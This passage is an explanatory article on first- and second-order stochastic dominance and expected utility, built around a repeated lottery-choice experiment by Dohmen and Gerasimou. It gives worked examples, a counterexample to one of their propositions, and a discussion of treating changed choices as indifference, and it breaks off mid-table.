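# Testing second-order stochastic dominance in repeated lottery choices, and how to treat indifference

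## Lotteries, dominance and repeated choice

Stochastic dominance is a relation between risky prospects. When one prospect dominates another, everyone in some broad class of people, such as those who like money or those who like money and dislike risk, ranks the two the same way. An observer can then predict a choice while knowing very little about the chooser. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, forms of the idea go back to 1932, but economists, statisticians and others adopted it widely only after 1969–1970.

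Experimenters can also use the relation to check whether people's choices fit the theory of rational choice under risk. They show people pairs of gambles in which one is known to dominate the other, and pay them according to what they choose. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) report an experiment of this kind in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, which they revised in December 2025 as *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*. A few of their gambles show how dominance works.

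### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a list of money prizes and their probabilities. Dohmen and Gerasimou's lottery A1 pays 0 with probability .10, 10 with probability .60 and 20 with probability .30, in pounds or euros. Its expected value, the average of the prizes weighted by their probabilities, is 12. A menu is the set of lotteries offered in one decision, so {A1, D} is a menu of two lotteries.

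Early probability theorists took expected value to be the measure of what a gamble is worth. Machina, in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, retells the example that made trouble for them, which Nicholas Bernoulli posed in 1728. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. The expected value of this game is infinite, yet few people would give up more than a moderate sum to play it. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli each replied that a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice as much as a gain of $1,000. On their proposal a person attaches a utility u(x) to every amount x and ranks lotteries by expected utility:

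p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

With a logarithmic utility function and $50,000 in the bank, the coin game is worth about $9.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the modern justification for this formula in 1944, when they proved that anyone whose ranking of lotteries obeys certain axioms ranks them as if by expected utility. Bonanno (2015) stresses that the utility function is only a tool for representing a ranking. It makes no sense to ask people what their utility function is, and multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the ranking.

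The shape of the utility function u matters because it expresses the person's attitude to risk. Suppose someone can have either A1 or 12 for certain. A risk-averse person prefers the certain 12, a risk-seeking person prefers A1, and a risk-neutral person is indifferent. A risk-averse person's u is concave, so each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. A risk-seeking person's u is convex, and a risk-neutral person's is a straight line. Most people buy insurance and so appear to be risk averse when the stakes are high, but Bonanno is firm that the three attitudes are tastes and that rationality does not dictate any of them.

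A risk-neutral person who likes money ranks any two lotteries by their means. One risk-averse person may take a gamble that another refuses, so knowing only that someone is risk averse is not always enough to predict their choice. Second-order stochastic dominance identifies the pairs of lotteries on which all risk-averse people who like money must agree.

### First-order dominance

Write F(x) for the probability that a lottery pays x or less. This is its cumulative distribution. A lottery p first-order dominates a lottery q if

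F_p(x) ≤ F_q(x) for every x, with strict inequality for some x.

In words, p gives at least as high a chance as q of exceeding every amount, and a higher chance for some amount.

Another of Dohmen and Gerasimou's lotteries, A2, pays 0, 10 and 20 with probabilities .20, .50 and .30. The chance of getting nothing is .20 under A2 and .10 under A1, and the chance of getting 10 or less is .70 under both, so A1 dominates A2.

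A2 can be represented by a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn. Tickets 1 to 20 pay nothing, 21 to 70 pay 10 and 71 to 100 pay 20. Raising tickets 11 to 20 from nothing to 10 turns A2 into A1, and no ticket pays less than before. Wolitzky, in *Comparing Risky Prospects*, uses the general form of this construction to prove that everyone with a non-decreasing utility function likes a first-order dominant lottery at least as well as the one it dominates. The converse also holds. If p does not dominate q, and the two differ, then q is more likely to reach some amount, and a person who cares only about reaching that amount will prefer q.

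Taking A2 when A1 is on offer is therefore a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever they feel about risk.

### Second-order dominance

Dohmen and Gerasimou's lotteries D and B1 have the same three prizes and the same mean as A1, but different probabilities. D pays 0, 10 and 20 with probabilities .15, .50 and .35, and B1 with probabilities .25, .30 and .45. None of the three lotteries first-order stochastically dominates another. A1 has the smallest chance of paying nothing, but also the smallest chance of paying 20.

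To compare such lotteries one adds up the cumulative distributions from the bottom. A lottery p second-order dominates a lottery q if

∫₀ˣ [F_p(t) − F_q(t)] dt ≤ 0 for every x, with strict inequality for some x,

where 0 is the lowest prize. The integral looks abstract, but the area under F up to x has a plain meaning: it is the average amount by which the lottery falls short of x. Lottery A1 falls short of 10 only when it pays nothing, which happens one time in ten, and then it falls short by 10, so the area under its distribution up to 10 is 1.0. Second-order dominance thus means that p has no larger an average shortfall than q from any target, and a smaller one from some target.

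| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Chance of 10 | Chance of 20 | Mean | Area up to 10 | Area up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | .10 | .60 | .30 | 12 | 1.0 | 8 |
| D | .15 | .50 | .35 | 12 | 1.5 | 8 |
| B1 | .25 | .30 | .45 | 12 | 2.5 | 8 |

The areas all equal 8 at 20 because each lottery has mean 12 and never pays more than 20, so it falls short of 20 by 8 on average. The areas grow linearly between prizes, so comparing them at the prizes is enough. At 10 they are 1.0 for A1, 1.5 for D and 2.5 for B1. A1 therefore second-order dominates both D and B1, and D second-order dominates B1.

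The classical theorem connects this arithmetic with preference. One lottery second-order dominates a different lottery if and only if every expected-utility maximizer with an increasing, concave utility function likes it at least as much. If the function is strictly concave, the preference is strict. Grant and Quiggin (2005) credit three pairs of economists with deriving the condition independently: Josef Hadar and William Russell (1969), Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy (1969), and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz (1970).

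The shortfalls show why the theorem is true. A person who values money only up to some target k has an expected utility of k minus the lottery's average shortfall from k, so they prefer whichever lottery has the smaller shortfall. If p has the smaller shortfall at every target, all such people prefer p. Any increasing concave utility function is, up to a constant, a weighted sum or average of these functions with different targets, so everyone with such a utility function also prefers p. If q has the smaller shortfall at some target k, the person with that target prefers q, so the preference for p is not unanimous.

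For lotteries with equal means, the proof in MIT's *Stochastic Dominance* lecture notes covers all three attitudes to risk at once. Let I(x) be the integral in the definition above. Integrating by parts twice turns the difference in expected utility into

EU(p) − EU(q) = ∫ u″(x) I(x) dx.

Dominance makes I(x) zero or negative everywhere. If u is concave, u″ is also zero or negative, so q cannot have the higher expected utility. If u is convex, the sign flips and the person favours the dominated lottery. If u is linear, u″ is zero and the expected utilities are equal. For example, with u(x) = √x, the expected utilities of A1, D and B1 are about 3.24, 3.15 and 2.96. With u(x) = x², they are 180, 190 and 210, which reverses the order. With u(x) = x, all three are 12.

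Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three natural definitions of "riskier" are equivalent for prospects with the same mean. The riskier prospect is the one that every risk-averse person likes less, the one produced by moving probability from the centre into the tails without changing the mean (a mean-preserving spread), and the one produced by adding noise that averages to zero. The lotteries here fit the last definition. D is the same as A1, except that when A1 pays 10, there is a one-in-six chance that the 10 is staked on a fair coin toss for double or nothing. B1 is obtained from D in the same way, but with a two-in-five chance of the toss. Machina plots lotteries over three fixed prizes as points in a triangle, with the chance of the worst prize along one side and the chance of the best up the other. A1, D and B1 lie on the straight line of lotteries with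 mean 12, and moving along it from A1 towards B1 increases risk without changing the mean.

Many pairs, such as B1 and A2, have no ranking of either kind. A2 has the smaller shortfall from 10 (2.0 against 2.5), while B1, with the higher mean, has the smaller shortfall from 20. A risk-averse person whose utility is the square root of x prefers B1, but one whose utility is the logarithm of 1 + x prefers A2. Rothschild and Stiglitz warned that it is not safe to compare variances instead. For example, a lottery that pays 1 with probability .1 and 11 with probability .9 has mean 10 and variance 9, while one that pays 8 with probability .8 and 18 with probability .2 has the same mean and variance 16. Someone with logarithmic utility prefers the second lottery, despite its larger variance, because its worst prize is 8 rather than 1.

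Someone who chooses D when A1 is available accepts more risk for the same average payment. Of the hundred tickets, five that pay 10 under A1 pay nothing under D, and another five pay 20 instead of 10. The choice may be careless, but it may equally reflect a taste for risk, or the person may be risk neutral and so indifferent between the two. Neither a taste for risk nor risk neutrality can explain choosing a first-order dominated lottery.

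### Preference and choice

Ordinal-utility maximization is a weaker theory than expected utility. It requires only that the person have one complete and transitive ranking of the lotteries, of any form, and choose the best from each menu. Complete means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitive means that if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. A strict ranking has no ties, so either A1 is better than D or D is better than A1. A weak ranking allows ties, and a tie is an indifference. The risk-neutral person, for whom A1, D and B1 are all worth 12, has a weak ranking with a three-way tie.

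A person with a strict ranking has one best lottery in each menu, but a person with a weak ranking, which allows ties, may have several and might choose any of them. Economists therefore describe behaviour by a choice correspondence C, which gives the set of all lotteries the person might choose from each menu. For someone strictly risk averse, C({A1, D}) = {A1}, while for the risk-neutral person it is {A1, D}. Dohmen and Gerasimou also let the set be empty, for a person who declines to choose.

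Anyone who maximizes a complete and transitive ranking, with or without ties, satisfies three conditions on C. An experimenter can check all three without knowing the ranking.

Because the ranking is transitive, choices must be too. If the person is willing to choose p from {p, q} and q from {q, r}, they must also be willing to choose p from {p, r}. Someone violates transitivity if they choose A1 over D and D over B1, but would only ever choose B1 from {A1, B1}.

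Contraction consistency requires that a person who might choose p from a menu still be willing to choose it after other lotteries are removed. Suppose someone picks D from {A1, D, B1} because it looks like a sensible compromise, but will take only A1 from {A1, D}. This violates contraction consistency, because removing B1, which they did not choose, has made them unwilling to choose D.

The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids direct reversals between two lotteries. If p is acceptable and q is not in a menu that contains both, then q must not be acceptable in any other menu that contains p. When the person can be indifferent, this axiom can rule out behaviour that contraction consistency allows. For example, someone who would take either lottery from {A1, D}, but only A1 from {A1, D, B1}, has treated D as equal to A1 in the first menu and as worse in the second. If the person always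 chooses something, the weak axiom implies contraction consistency.

All three conditions compare choices across different menus, but the most awkward evidence comes from repeated choices from the same menu. Dohmen and Gerasimou recount that a large body of work in economics and psychology shows that people who face the same decision problem again often choose differently, and that researchers have often taken this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. A person with a fixed strict ranking would choose the same lottery every time. If the menu is {A1, A2} and someone who likes money takes A1 the first time and A2 the second, they have made at least one mistake. If the menu is {A1, D}, each choice is reasonable for somebody, and the question is whether both can be reasonable for the same person.

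## What expected utility requires across dominance-ranked pairs

A single choice from {A1, D} cannot contradict expected utility, but choices from two menus can. Someone who takes the safer lottery from {A1, D} and the riskier one from {D, B1} seems to avoid risk in the first menu and seek it in the second. Dohmen and Gerasimou formalized the requirement that risk attitudes be consistent across such menus as Stability of Attitudes to Risk, which they could not find in the earlier literature.

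### The requirement and its proof

Suppose that p₁ second-order dominates p₂, that q₁ second-order dominates q₂, and that the four lotteries have an overlapping range. This last condition means that the intervals from each lottery's lowest prize to its highest share more than a single point. The requirement is then that

p₁ ∈ C({p₁, p₂}) if and only if q₁ ∈ C({q₁, q₂}).

Expected utility requires that a person who is willing to take the dominant lottery from one ranked pair be willing to take it from every other. Dohmen and Gerasimou score their subjects by a slightly stricter rule. A subject passes by choosing only the dominant lottery in every ranked pair, only the dominated one in every pair, or both in every pair over the course of the experiment. A subject who declines to choose in every pair also passes.

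The condition about ranges is there because the same person may play safe with small amounts and gamble with large ones, as Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage pointed out in 1948. If one pair of lotteries pays between 0 and 20 and another pays between 1,000 and 2,000, a person can have different attitudes to risk in the two pairs without contradicting expected utility.

Dohmen and Gerasimou offer a proof that every expected-utility maximizer meets the requirement. Suppose someone with an increasing utility function u is willing to take p₁ from the first pair but will take only q₂, the dominated lottery, from the second. Then p₁ has at least as high an expected utility as p₂, and q₂ has a strictly higher expected utility than q₁. They cite two theorems of Hadar and Russell to infer from the first inequality that u is concave over the range of p₁, and from the second that u is strictly convex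 over the range of q₁. The ranges overlap, and no function is both concave and strictly convex on the same interval, so they conclude that no such person exists.

The weak step in the proof is inferring the shape of u from a choice. The classical theorem states that if p₁ dominates p₂, then everyone with a concave utility function likes p₁ at least as much. The proof relies on the converse, that anyone who likes p₁ at least as much has a concave utility function, which is false. The difference in expected utility between two lotteries with the same mean is a weighted total of the curvature of u over the whole range of prizes, so a person can prefer the dominant lottery because u is strongly concave in one place, even if it is convex in another.

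### A counterexample

Suppose a person's utilities for prizes of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 are 0, 6, 10, 11 and 20, so the person always prefers more money to less. In lottery E, each prize is equally likely, and lotteries L and H are two safer versions of E.

| | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Mean | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the prize | 0 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 20 | | |
| L | .1 | .4 | .1 | .2 | .2 | 10 | 9.6 |
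| E | .2 | .2 | .2 | .2 | .2 | 10 | 9.4 |
| H | .2 | .2 | .1 | .4 | .1 | 10 | 8.6 |

Moving a probability of .1 from 0 and another .1 from 10 onto 5 turns E into L, and moving .1 from 10 and .1 from 20 onto 15 turns E into H. Both changes reduce the spread and leave the mean unchanged, so L and H each second-order dominate E.

The person prefers L to E but E to H. The first preference depends only on whether the utility of 5 (which is 6) exceeds the average utility of 0 and 10 (which is 5), and it does. The second depends only on whether the utility of 15 (which is 11) exceeds the average utility of 10 and 20 (which is 15), and it does not. All three lotteries range from 0 to 20, so the condition about overlapping ranges does not exclude this case. An expected-utility maximizer can therefore violate the requirement, and the proposition is false in general. The utilities have much the shape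 that Friedman and Savage described. Restricting the requirement to overlapping ranges does not help when each lottery covers both the part of the scale where the person avoids risk and the part where the person seeks it.

A second, smaller fault is that the wording does not require the two lotteries in a pair to have the same mean. A1 first-order dominates A2 and so, by the usual definition, also second-order dominates it. Someone with the utility function x² chooses A1 over A2, as would anyone who likes money, and chooses D over A1 because they like risk. Read literally, this person violates the requirement by choosing the dominant lottery in one pair and the dominated one in the other, and so would every other risk seeker.

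The December 2024 version of Dohmen and Gerasimou's *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* gives the same proposition and proof as the April 2025 discussion paper, so the objection applies to both. The abstract of their December 2025 revision describes the same experiment but does not mention the requirement.

### Why the test works for A1, D and B1

The experiment itself escapes the problem, because it applies the requirement to only three pairs, {A1, D}, {D, B1} and {A1, B1}. These pairs are special. Subtract the probabilities of the second lottery from those of the first, in the order 0, 10, 20:

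A1 − D = .05 × (−1, 2, −1)

D − B1 = .10 × (−1, 2, −1)

A1 − B1 = .15 × (−1, 2, −1)

The three differences are multiples of one another. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the differences in expected utility are .05K, .10K and .15K, where

K = 2u(10) − u(0) − u(20).

In all three pairs, the person prefers the dominant lottery if K is positive, prefers the dominated lottery if K is negative, and is indifferent if K is zero. This holds for any shape of u, even one as irregular as in the counterexample.

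The general principle behind this is strong independence, which Lim and Strzalecki formulated in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (2026). If p₂ − q₂ = λ(p₁ − q₁) for some positive number λ, and a person prefers p₁ to q₁, then they must prefer p₂ to q₂. Lim and Strzalecki wanted to replace the standard independence axiom, under which a preference between two lotteries must survive when both are mixed with the same third lottery. The standard axiom works well if an observer knows the person's choice from every possible pair, but an experiment yields only a few choices. The two choices in the Allais paradox, for instance, do not violate the standard axiom directly, because neither pair is a mixture of the other. Both pairs are mixtures of a third pair that the subject never sees. The choices do violate strong independence, because the difference between the two lotteries is the same in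 both pairs.

D is the same as a two-thirds chance of playing A1 and a one-third chance of playing B1, so by the standard independence axiom, anyone who prefers A1 to B1 should place D between them. The stable-attitudes test, as Dohmen and Gerasimou use it, is therefore a mild test of independence. Expected utility implies that indifference curves in Machina's triangle are straight and parallel, but because these three lotteries lie on one line, straight curves are enough to pass. A person whose indifference curves are straight but fan out would pass without being an expected-utility maximizer.

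The test is still stricter than a test of ordinal-utility maximization. If a subject chooses once from each of the three pairs, eight patterns are possible. Six fit some strict ranking, and the other two are cycles, such as A1 over D, D over B1 and B1 over A1. Expected utility with strict preferences allows only two of the eight patterns, in which the subject chooses either the dominant lottery every time or the dominated lottery every time.

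### What the three choices reveal

K is positive exactly when u(10) is greater than the average of u(0) and u(20), meaning the person prefers 10 for certain to a fair coin toss for 20 or nothing. All three menus test this same preference with different amounts at stake, and a subject who always chooses the dominant lottery has chosen consistently across them.

That is much less than showing that u is concave. For the person in the counterexample, the utility of 10 is the average of the utilities of 0 and 20, so K is zero and they are indifferent between A1, D and B1. Judging by these three lotteries, they are risk neutral. Yet they would choose a coin toss between 10 and 20 over a certain 15, because the coin toss has an expected utility of 15 and a certain 15 has a utility of only 11. If their utility for 10 rises from 10 to 10.5, K becomes positive and they choose the dominant lottery in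 all three menus, but they still prefer that coin toss to a certain 15.

Dohmen and Gerasimou write that, for subjects who satisfy the rest of expected utility, the three consistent patterns are necessary and sufficient for revealed risk aversion, risk seeking and risk neutrality. This is right if the labels describe the subject's attitude to one coin toss between 0 and 20, but wrong if they describe the whole utility function.

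A failure also does not necessarily rule out expected utility maximization. Suppose that in one round a subject chooses A1 from {A1, D} and B1 from {D, B1}. An expected utility maximizer with a strict preference in these pairs could not make both choices, because K cannot be both positive and negative. But if K is zero, either lottery is a best choice in each menu, so the pattern is consistent with expected utility. Dohmen and Gerasimou also note that a violation in a single round rules out a strictly risk-averse or strictly risk-seeking subject but not a risk-neutral one.

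### The experiment

The three pairs were part of a larger design in which Dohmen and Gerasimou built seven lotteries from prizes of 0, 9, 10, 20 and 24 pounds or euros.

| Lottery | 0 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 24 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | .10 | – | .60 | .30 | – | 12 |
| A2 | .20 | – | .50 | .30 | – | 11 |
| B1 | .25 | – | .30 | .45 | – | 12 |
| B2 | .25 | .40 | – | – | .35 | 12 |
| C1 | .625 | – | .150 | .225 | – | 6 |
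| C2 | .625 | .200 | – | – | .175 | 6 |
| D | .15 | – | .50 | .35 | – | 12 |

Seven lotteries can form 120 menus of two or more, and the experiment used 15 of them. Nine of these have two lotteries. In {A1, A2} and {A2, D} one lottery first-order dominates the other, and {A1, D}, {B1, D} and {A1, B1} are the pairs for the stable-attitudes test. The other four pairs are {B1, B2}, {C1, C2}, {A1, B2} and {B2, D}. The four menus with three lotteries are {A1, A2, C1}, {A1, A2, C2}, {A1, B1, B2} and {B1, B2, D}, and the two with four are {A1, B1, B2, D} and {A1, A2, C1, C2}. Checking contraction consistency and the weak axiom requires the larger menus.

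Each subject saw each of the 15 menus five times, making 75 decisions without feedback. Each menu appeared once in the first 15 decisions and once in the last 15, in the same order both times and for every subject, so the beginning and end can be compared directly. In the 45 decisions between, each menu appeared three times in an order that the computer shuffled separately for each subject, so the same menu could appear twice in a row. Dohmen and Gerasimou define the second round as the decisions a subject made on seeing each menu for the second time, and define the third and fourth rounds likewise.

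Each screen let subjects defer the decision by selecting "I'm not choosing now". At the end of the session, the experimenters drew one of the 75 decisions at random, played out the lottery the subject had chosen and paid the prize. If the subject had deferred that decision, they had to choose from the menu then, with no new information, and lost 0.50 from the prize. Since only one decision in 75 counted, a deferral cost about two-thirds of a penny on average. Even this small fee gives a subject who is merely indifferent between the lotteries a reason to pick one.

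Everyone also received a flat payment of 5, and in the later sessions another 2 for answering additional questions. Subjects had to correctly answer three questions about the instructions before starting. They knew that nobody could collect their money and leave during the first hour, which removed the main reason to rush. After the 75 decisions, they filled in questionnaires, including a 16-question test of cognitive ability.

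The sessions took place at the University of St Andrews in January 2022 (100 subjects) and May 2023 (115), and at the University of Bonn in December 2022 and January 2023 (107). A recording fault lost some responses from 14 subjects in the first sessions, so Dohmen and Gerasimou discarded all data from those subjects, leaving 308.

### The four pairs described as unranked

Dohmen and Gerasimou describe the pairs {B1, B2}, {C1, C2}, {A1, B2} and {B2, D} as having no second-order ranking, but all four are ranked under the definition they give. They expected subjects to find these pairs harder and to be more likely to defer, especially with {B1, B2} and {C1, C2}.

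B2 is B1 with two of its payoffs replaced by gambles. The payoff of 10 becomes a gamble that pays 9 with probability 14/15 and 24 with probability 1/15, and the payoff of 20 becomes one that pays 9 with probability 4/15 and 24 with probability 11/15. These gambles have means of 10 and 20, so they add risk without changing the expected payoff. The result is B2, which pays 9 with probability .40 and 24 with probability .35. B2 is therefore a mean-preserving spread of B1, and every risk-averse person prefers B1. A1 and D dominate B1, so they also dominate B2, as the average shortfalls confirm.

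| Lottery | Shortfall from 9 | From 10 | From 20 | From 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 12 |
| D | 1.35 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 12 |
| B1 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 12 |
| B2 | 2.25 | 2.9 | 9.4 | 12 |

B2's shortfall is never strictly the smallest. Dohmen and Gerasimou report that A1 and D dominate B2 only up to an amount of 22.143, and they call this "nearly" second-order dominance. Omitting B2's cumulative probability of .65 between 9 and 10 from the sum gives 22.143 for both A1 and D, so the most likely explanation is an arithmetic error.

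The correction changes what the experiment can show. The lotteries with mean 12 form a single chain from safest to riskiest, A1, D, B1, B2. C1 dominates C2 in the same way that B1 dominates B2, and A1 dominates every other lottery it appears with. Each of the 15 menus therefore contains one lottery that every strictly risk-averse expected-utility maximizer must choose. It is A1 wherever A1 is on offer, D wherever D is on offer without A1, B1 in one of the two remaining menus, and C1 in the other. Two strictly risk-averse people cannot reasonably disagree about any menu. Subjects may still have found some menus hard, because it takes work to see that B1 is a safer version of B2, but not because dominance left the best choice undetermined.

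The correction also makes the counterexample matter in practice. Seven of the nine pairs have equal means and a second-order ranking. The requirement as Dohmen and Gerasimou word it covers all seven, but expected utility does not imply it for all of them. A person whose utilities for prizes of 0, 9, 10, 20 and 24 are 0, 9, 11, 20 and 30 has an expected utility of 12.6 for A1, 12.5 for D, 12.3 for B1 and 14.1 for B2. This person chooses the dominant lottery from all three pairs of the stable-attitudes test, but chooses the dominated one from {B1, B2} because they value the prize of 24 especially highly. If the scoring had used all seven pairs, they would have failed despite maximizing expected utility. The test is valid because it scores only the three pairs whose differences are proportional.

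### The independence test

The menus {B1, B2} and {C1, C2} separately test independence. C1 is the same as an even chance of playing B1 or getting nothing, and C2 is the same as an even chance of playing B2 or getting nothing. The difference in expected utility between C1 and C2 is therefore half the difference between B1 and B2. An expected-utility maximizer who prefers B1 to B2 must prefer C1 to C2, and one who is indifferent in the first menu must be indifferent in the second.

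Allais and the experimenters who followed him usually tested independence with extreme prizes or a certain payment in one of the menus, where they could predict how people would violate it. Dohmen and Gerasimou deliberately avoided both. Neither of their menus contains a certain payment, and the two lotteries in each menu have the same mean, so people have no obvious temptation to violate independence.

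Halving the difference creates a complication that Lim and Strzalecki discuss for tests of this kind. Suppose a subject maximizes expected utility but adds random error to the value of each lottery. The same amount of error will overturn a small difference more often than a large one, so the subject will choose against their preference more often in {C1, C2} than in {B1, B2}. Their choices will then appear to violate independence even though their preference satisfies it. Lim and Strzalecki propose using pairs whose differences are equal as well as parallel. Here one could replace B2 in the first menu with an even chance of B1 or B2. The difference between B1 and this new lottery equals that between C1 and C2, so errors of the same size would affect both menus equally. The three pairs of the stable-attitudes test have a similar imbalance. The difference in expected utility is three times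 as large in {A1, B1} as in {A1, D}, so a subject who makes errors should choose against their preference more often in {A1, D}.

### Testing all the choices at once

Separate tests can all succeed on a set of choices that no utility function fits. Peter Fishburn solved this problem in 1975, in *Separation theorems and expected utilities*, with a condition that covers all the choices together. For each choice, subtract the probabilities of the rejected lottery from those of the chosen one. This gives one list of numbers per choice, d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. Fishburn's theorem states that some utility function makes every choice strictly best if and only if there are no weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and with a sum of one, such that

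w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ = 0.

If a utility function fits, each difference has positive expected utility, so any weighted average of the differences does too and cannot be zero. The converse follows from Gordan's lemma, a standard result in geometry. If no weighted average of the differences is zero, some flat surface through the origin has all of them strictly on one side, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the utilities.

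A subject who takes A1 from {A1, D} and B1 from {D, B1} violates expected utility with these two choices alone. The differences in probabilities between the chosen and rejected lotteries are .05 × (−1, 2, −1) and −.10 × (−1, 2, −1), which cancel when weighted by two-thirds and one-third. In the counterexample, the choices of L over E and E over H pass because only the first difference involves the prize 0, so the second cannot cancel it.

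The theorem also exposes a gap in the tests that Dohmen and Gerasimou apply. They count someone as an expected-utility maximizer if the person maximizes one complete and transitive ranking and passes the tests of first-order dominance, independence and stable attitudes. Imagine a subject who follows the strict ranking C2, A1, D, B2, B1, A2, C1 in every menu. They choose A1 from {A1, A2} and D from {A2, D}, as first-order dominance requires. They choose B2 over B1 and C2 over C1, as independence requires, and the dominant lottery in the three stable-attitudes pairs. They pass everything. But they also choose C2 from {A1, A2, C2} and A1 from {A1, B2}, so they rank an even chance of B2 or nothing above B2 itself. No menu contains both B2 and C2, and so no single test catches this. Fishburn's condition does:

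2(C2 − A1) + (A1 − B2) + 6(A1 − A2) + 6(D − A2) = 0.

Dividing the coefficients by 15 gives weights of the kind the theorem rules out. Probably few subjects behaved like this, since C2 has half the mean of A1, but the example shows why one should test the theory directly.

The search for weights is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. For the choices from the nine pairs, it has nine unknown weights and six equations, one for each prize and one for the sum of the weights. Lim and Strzalecki also give an equivalent axiom. If one difference is a sum of non-negative multiples of others, and the person made the corresponding choice in each of the others, they must make it in that one too. This version is easier to compare with the standard axioms but much slower to check, because one has to go through every order of the pairs and both directions of each, which is about 186 million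 arrangements for nine pairs.

The condition restricts choices only if the differences can cancel, which is why Lim and Strzalecki warn against drawing every lottery's prizes at random. It also treats each choice as a strict preference. Lim and Strzalecki exclude ties because a person who is indifferent between all lotteries could make any choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou cannot exclude ties, since indifference is one of the things they want to study. They can assume that their subjects prefer more money to less, which rules out complete indifference but not risk neutrality.

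### Adding risk aversion

Fishburn's theorem extends to the question of whether an increasing and concave utility function fits the choices. Lim and Strzalecki state the answer as a cancellation condition. Suppose that a person has chosen p₁ over q₁, p₂ over q₂, and so on up to pₙ₋₁ over qₙ₋₁, and take any non-negative weights α₁, …, αₙ with a sum of one. If the mixture

α₁q₁ + … + αₙ₋₁qₙ₋₁ + αₙpₙ

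second-order dominates, or equals, the mixture

α₁p₁ + … + αₙ₋₁pₙ₋₁ + αₙqₙ,

then the person must choose pₙ over qₙ. The first mixture contains all the lotteries that the person rejected, which for them is a handicap. If it is nevertheless the better mixture for every risk-averse person, then pₙ must be making up for the handicap, and so it must be better than qₙ. A set of choices satisfies the condition if and only if some increasing, concave utility function makes every choice strictly best.

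With a single pair, the condition reduces to choosing the dominant lottery. With more pairs, it also restricts choices between lotteries that have no ranking, such as A2 and B1. Suppose someone takes A2 over B1, and then chooses between an even chance of A2 or nothing and an even chance of B2 or nothing. This second pair has no ranking either, and it shares no lottery with the first, but the condition still determines the choice. Suppose the person took the even chance of B2, and give the first pair a weight of one-third and the second a weight of two-thirds. The chosen lotteries then combine into an equal chance of A2, B2 or nothing, and the rejected ones into an equal chance of B1, A2 or nothing. The rejected mixture dominates the chosen one because B1 dominates B2, so the person must take the even chance of A2 instead.

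Dohmen and Gerasimou never offer A2 with B1 or B2, and the condition is much simpler for their 15 menus. Every menu has a dominant lottery, so a subject's choices in one round fit strict preferences and risk aversion if and only if the subject picks the dominant lottery in all 15. A subject who takes B2 over B1 even once has made a mistake, is indifferent between them, or has a utility function that is not concave.

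## The view that changed choices reveal indifference

A risk-neutral person who sees {A1, D} five times has no reason to choose the same lottery every time. Suppose they settle every such choice by tossing a coin. One round of {A1, D}, {D, B1} and {A1, B1} can produce eight patterns of choice, and only two of them fit expected utility with strict preferences. An experimenter who allows only strict preferences will therefore reject expected utility for this person with probability 3/4. With probability 1/4, the person's choices will form a cycle. Yet this person has a complete and transitive ranking and always chooses a best lottery.

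Utility theory allows people to be indifferent between lotteries, so a test that rules out indifference is stricter than the theory. Indifference may also be common. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 subjects choose more than one item from menus of consumer goods, and most came close to maximizing a ranking with at least one tie. If people are indifferent between lotteries as often, some of the changed choices that researchers count against utility theory are consistent with it.

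### An old idea and an old warning

The idea goes back at least to the 1950s. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak 1958, published in 1959) lists it among five ways to deal with people who choose inconsistently. The first is to keep the theory as a standard of rationality and call every deviation an error. The second is to defend the theory as a description and argue that the experimenter misidentified the options, since a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes may not be the same thing. The third is to read every inconsistency as indifference. The fourth is to define preference by frequency, as Mosteller and Nogee did when they called a subject indifferent who chose each option half the time. The fifth, which Davidson and Marschak adopted, is to build choice probabilities into the axioms.

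If changed choices reveal indifference, someone who chooses a over b and soon afterwards b over a is indifferent between them. Someone whose choices form a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, is indifferent between all the options in it. Davidson and Marschak warned that in practice this view would "probably make indifference all-pervasive".

If each changed choice reveals indifference, a few changes can imply indifference between many lotteries. Suppose a subject once takes D over A1, once takes B1 over D and once takes B2 over B1, but takes the safer lottery in the other twelve choices from these three menus. By transitivity, the subject is then indifferent between all four lotteries, and the twelve safe choices are disregarded. Davidson and Marschak preferred an approach that uses those twelve choices. They call a subject indifferent between two options only if the probability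 of choosing each is exactly one-half. Someone who takes A1 over D four times in five therefore prefers A1 "stochastically", if that frequency reflects the true probability.

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Dohmen and Gerasimou replied that the warning may well be right if analysts build sets of tied options without guidance from theory. In their method, a changed choice only makes two lotteries candidates for a tie, and the tie must then hold in every other menu where it matters. The subject above would also have to make each of these choices at least once: B1 from {A1, B1}, B2 from {A1, B2}, and each of the four lotteries from {A1, B1, B2, D}. A subject who misses any of them fails the test instead of passing as indifferent.

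### Merging the rounds

A single decision reveals only one of the lotteries a person might choose from a menu. The natural way to find the others is to offer the menu again. Dohmen and Gerasimou cite the graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green (1995) in support of this approach, and they know of no earlier experiment with repeated menus that followed it.

For each subject and menu, the merged choice is the set of lotteries that the subject picked at least once in the five decisions, ignoring deferrals. It is empty only if the subject deferred all five times.

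| Menu | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Merged choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, A2} | deferred | A2 | A1 | A2 | A1 | {A1, A2} |
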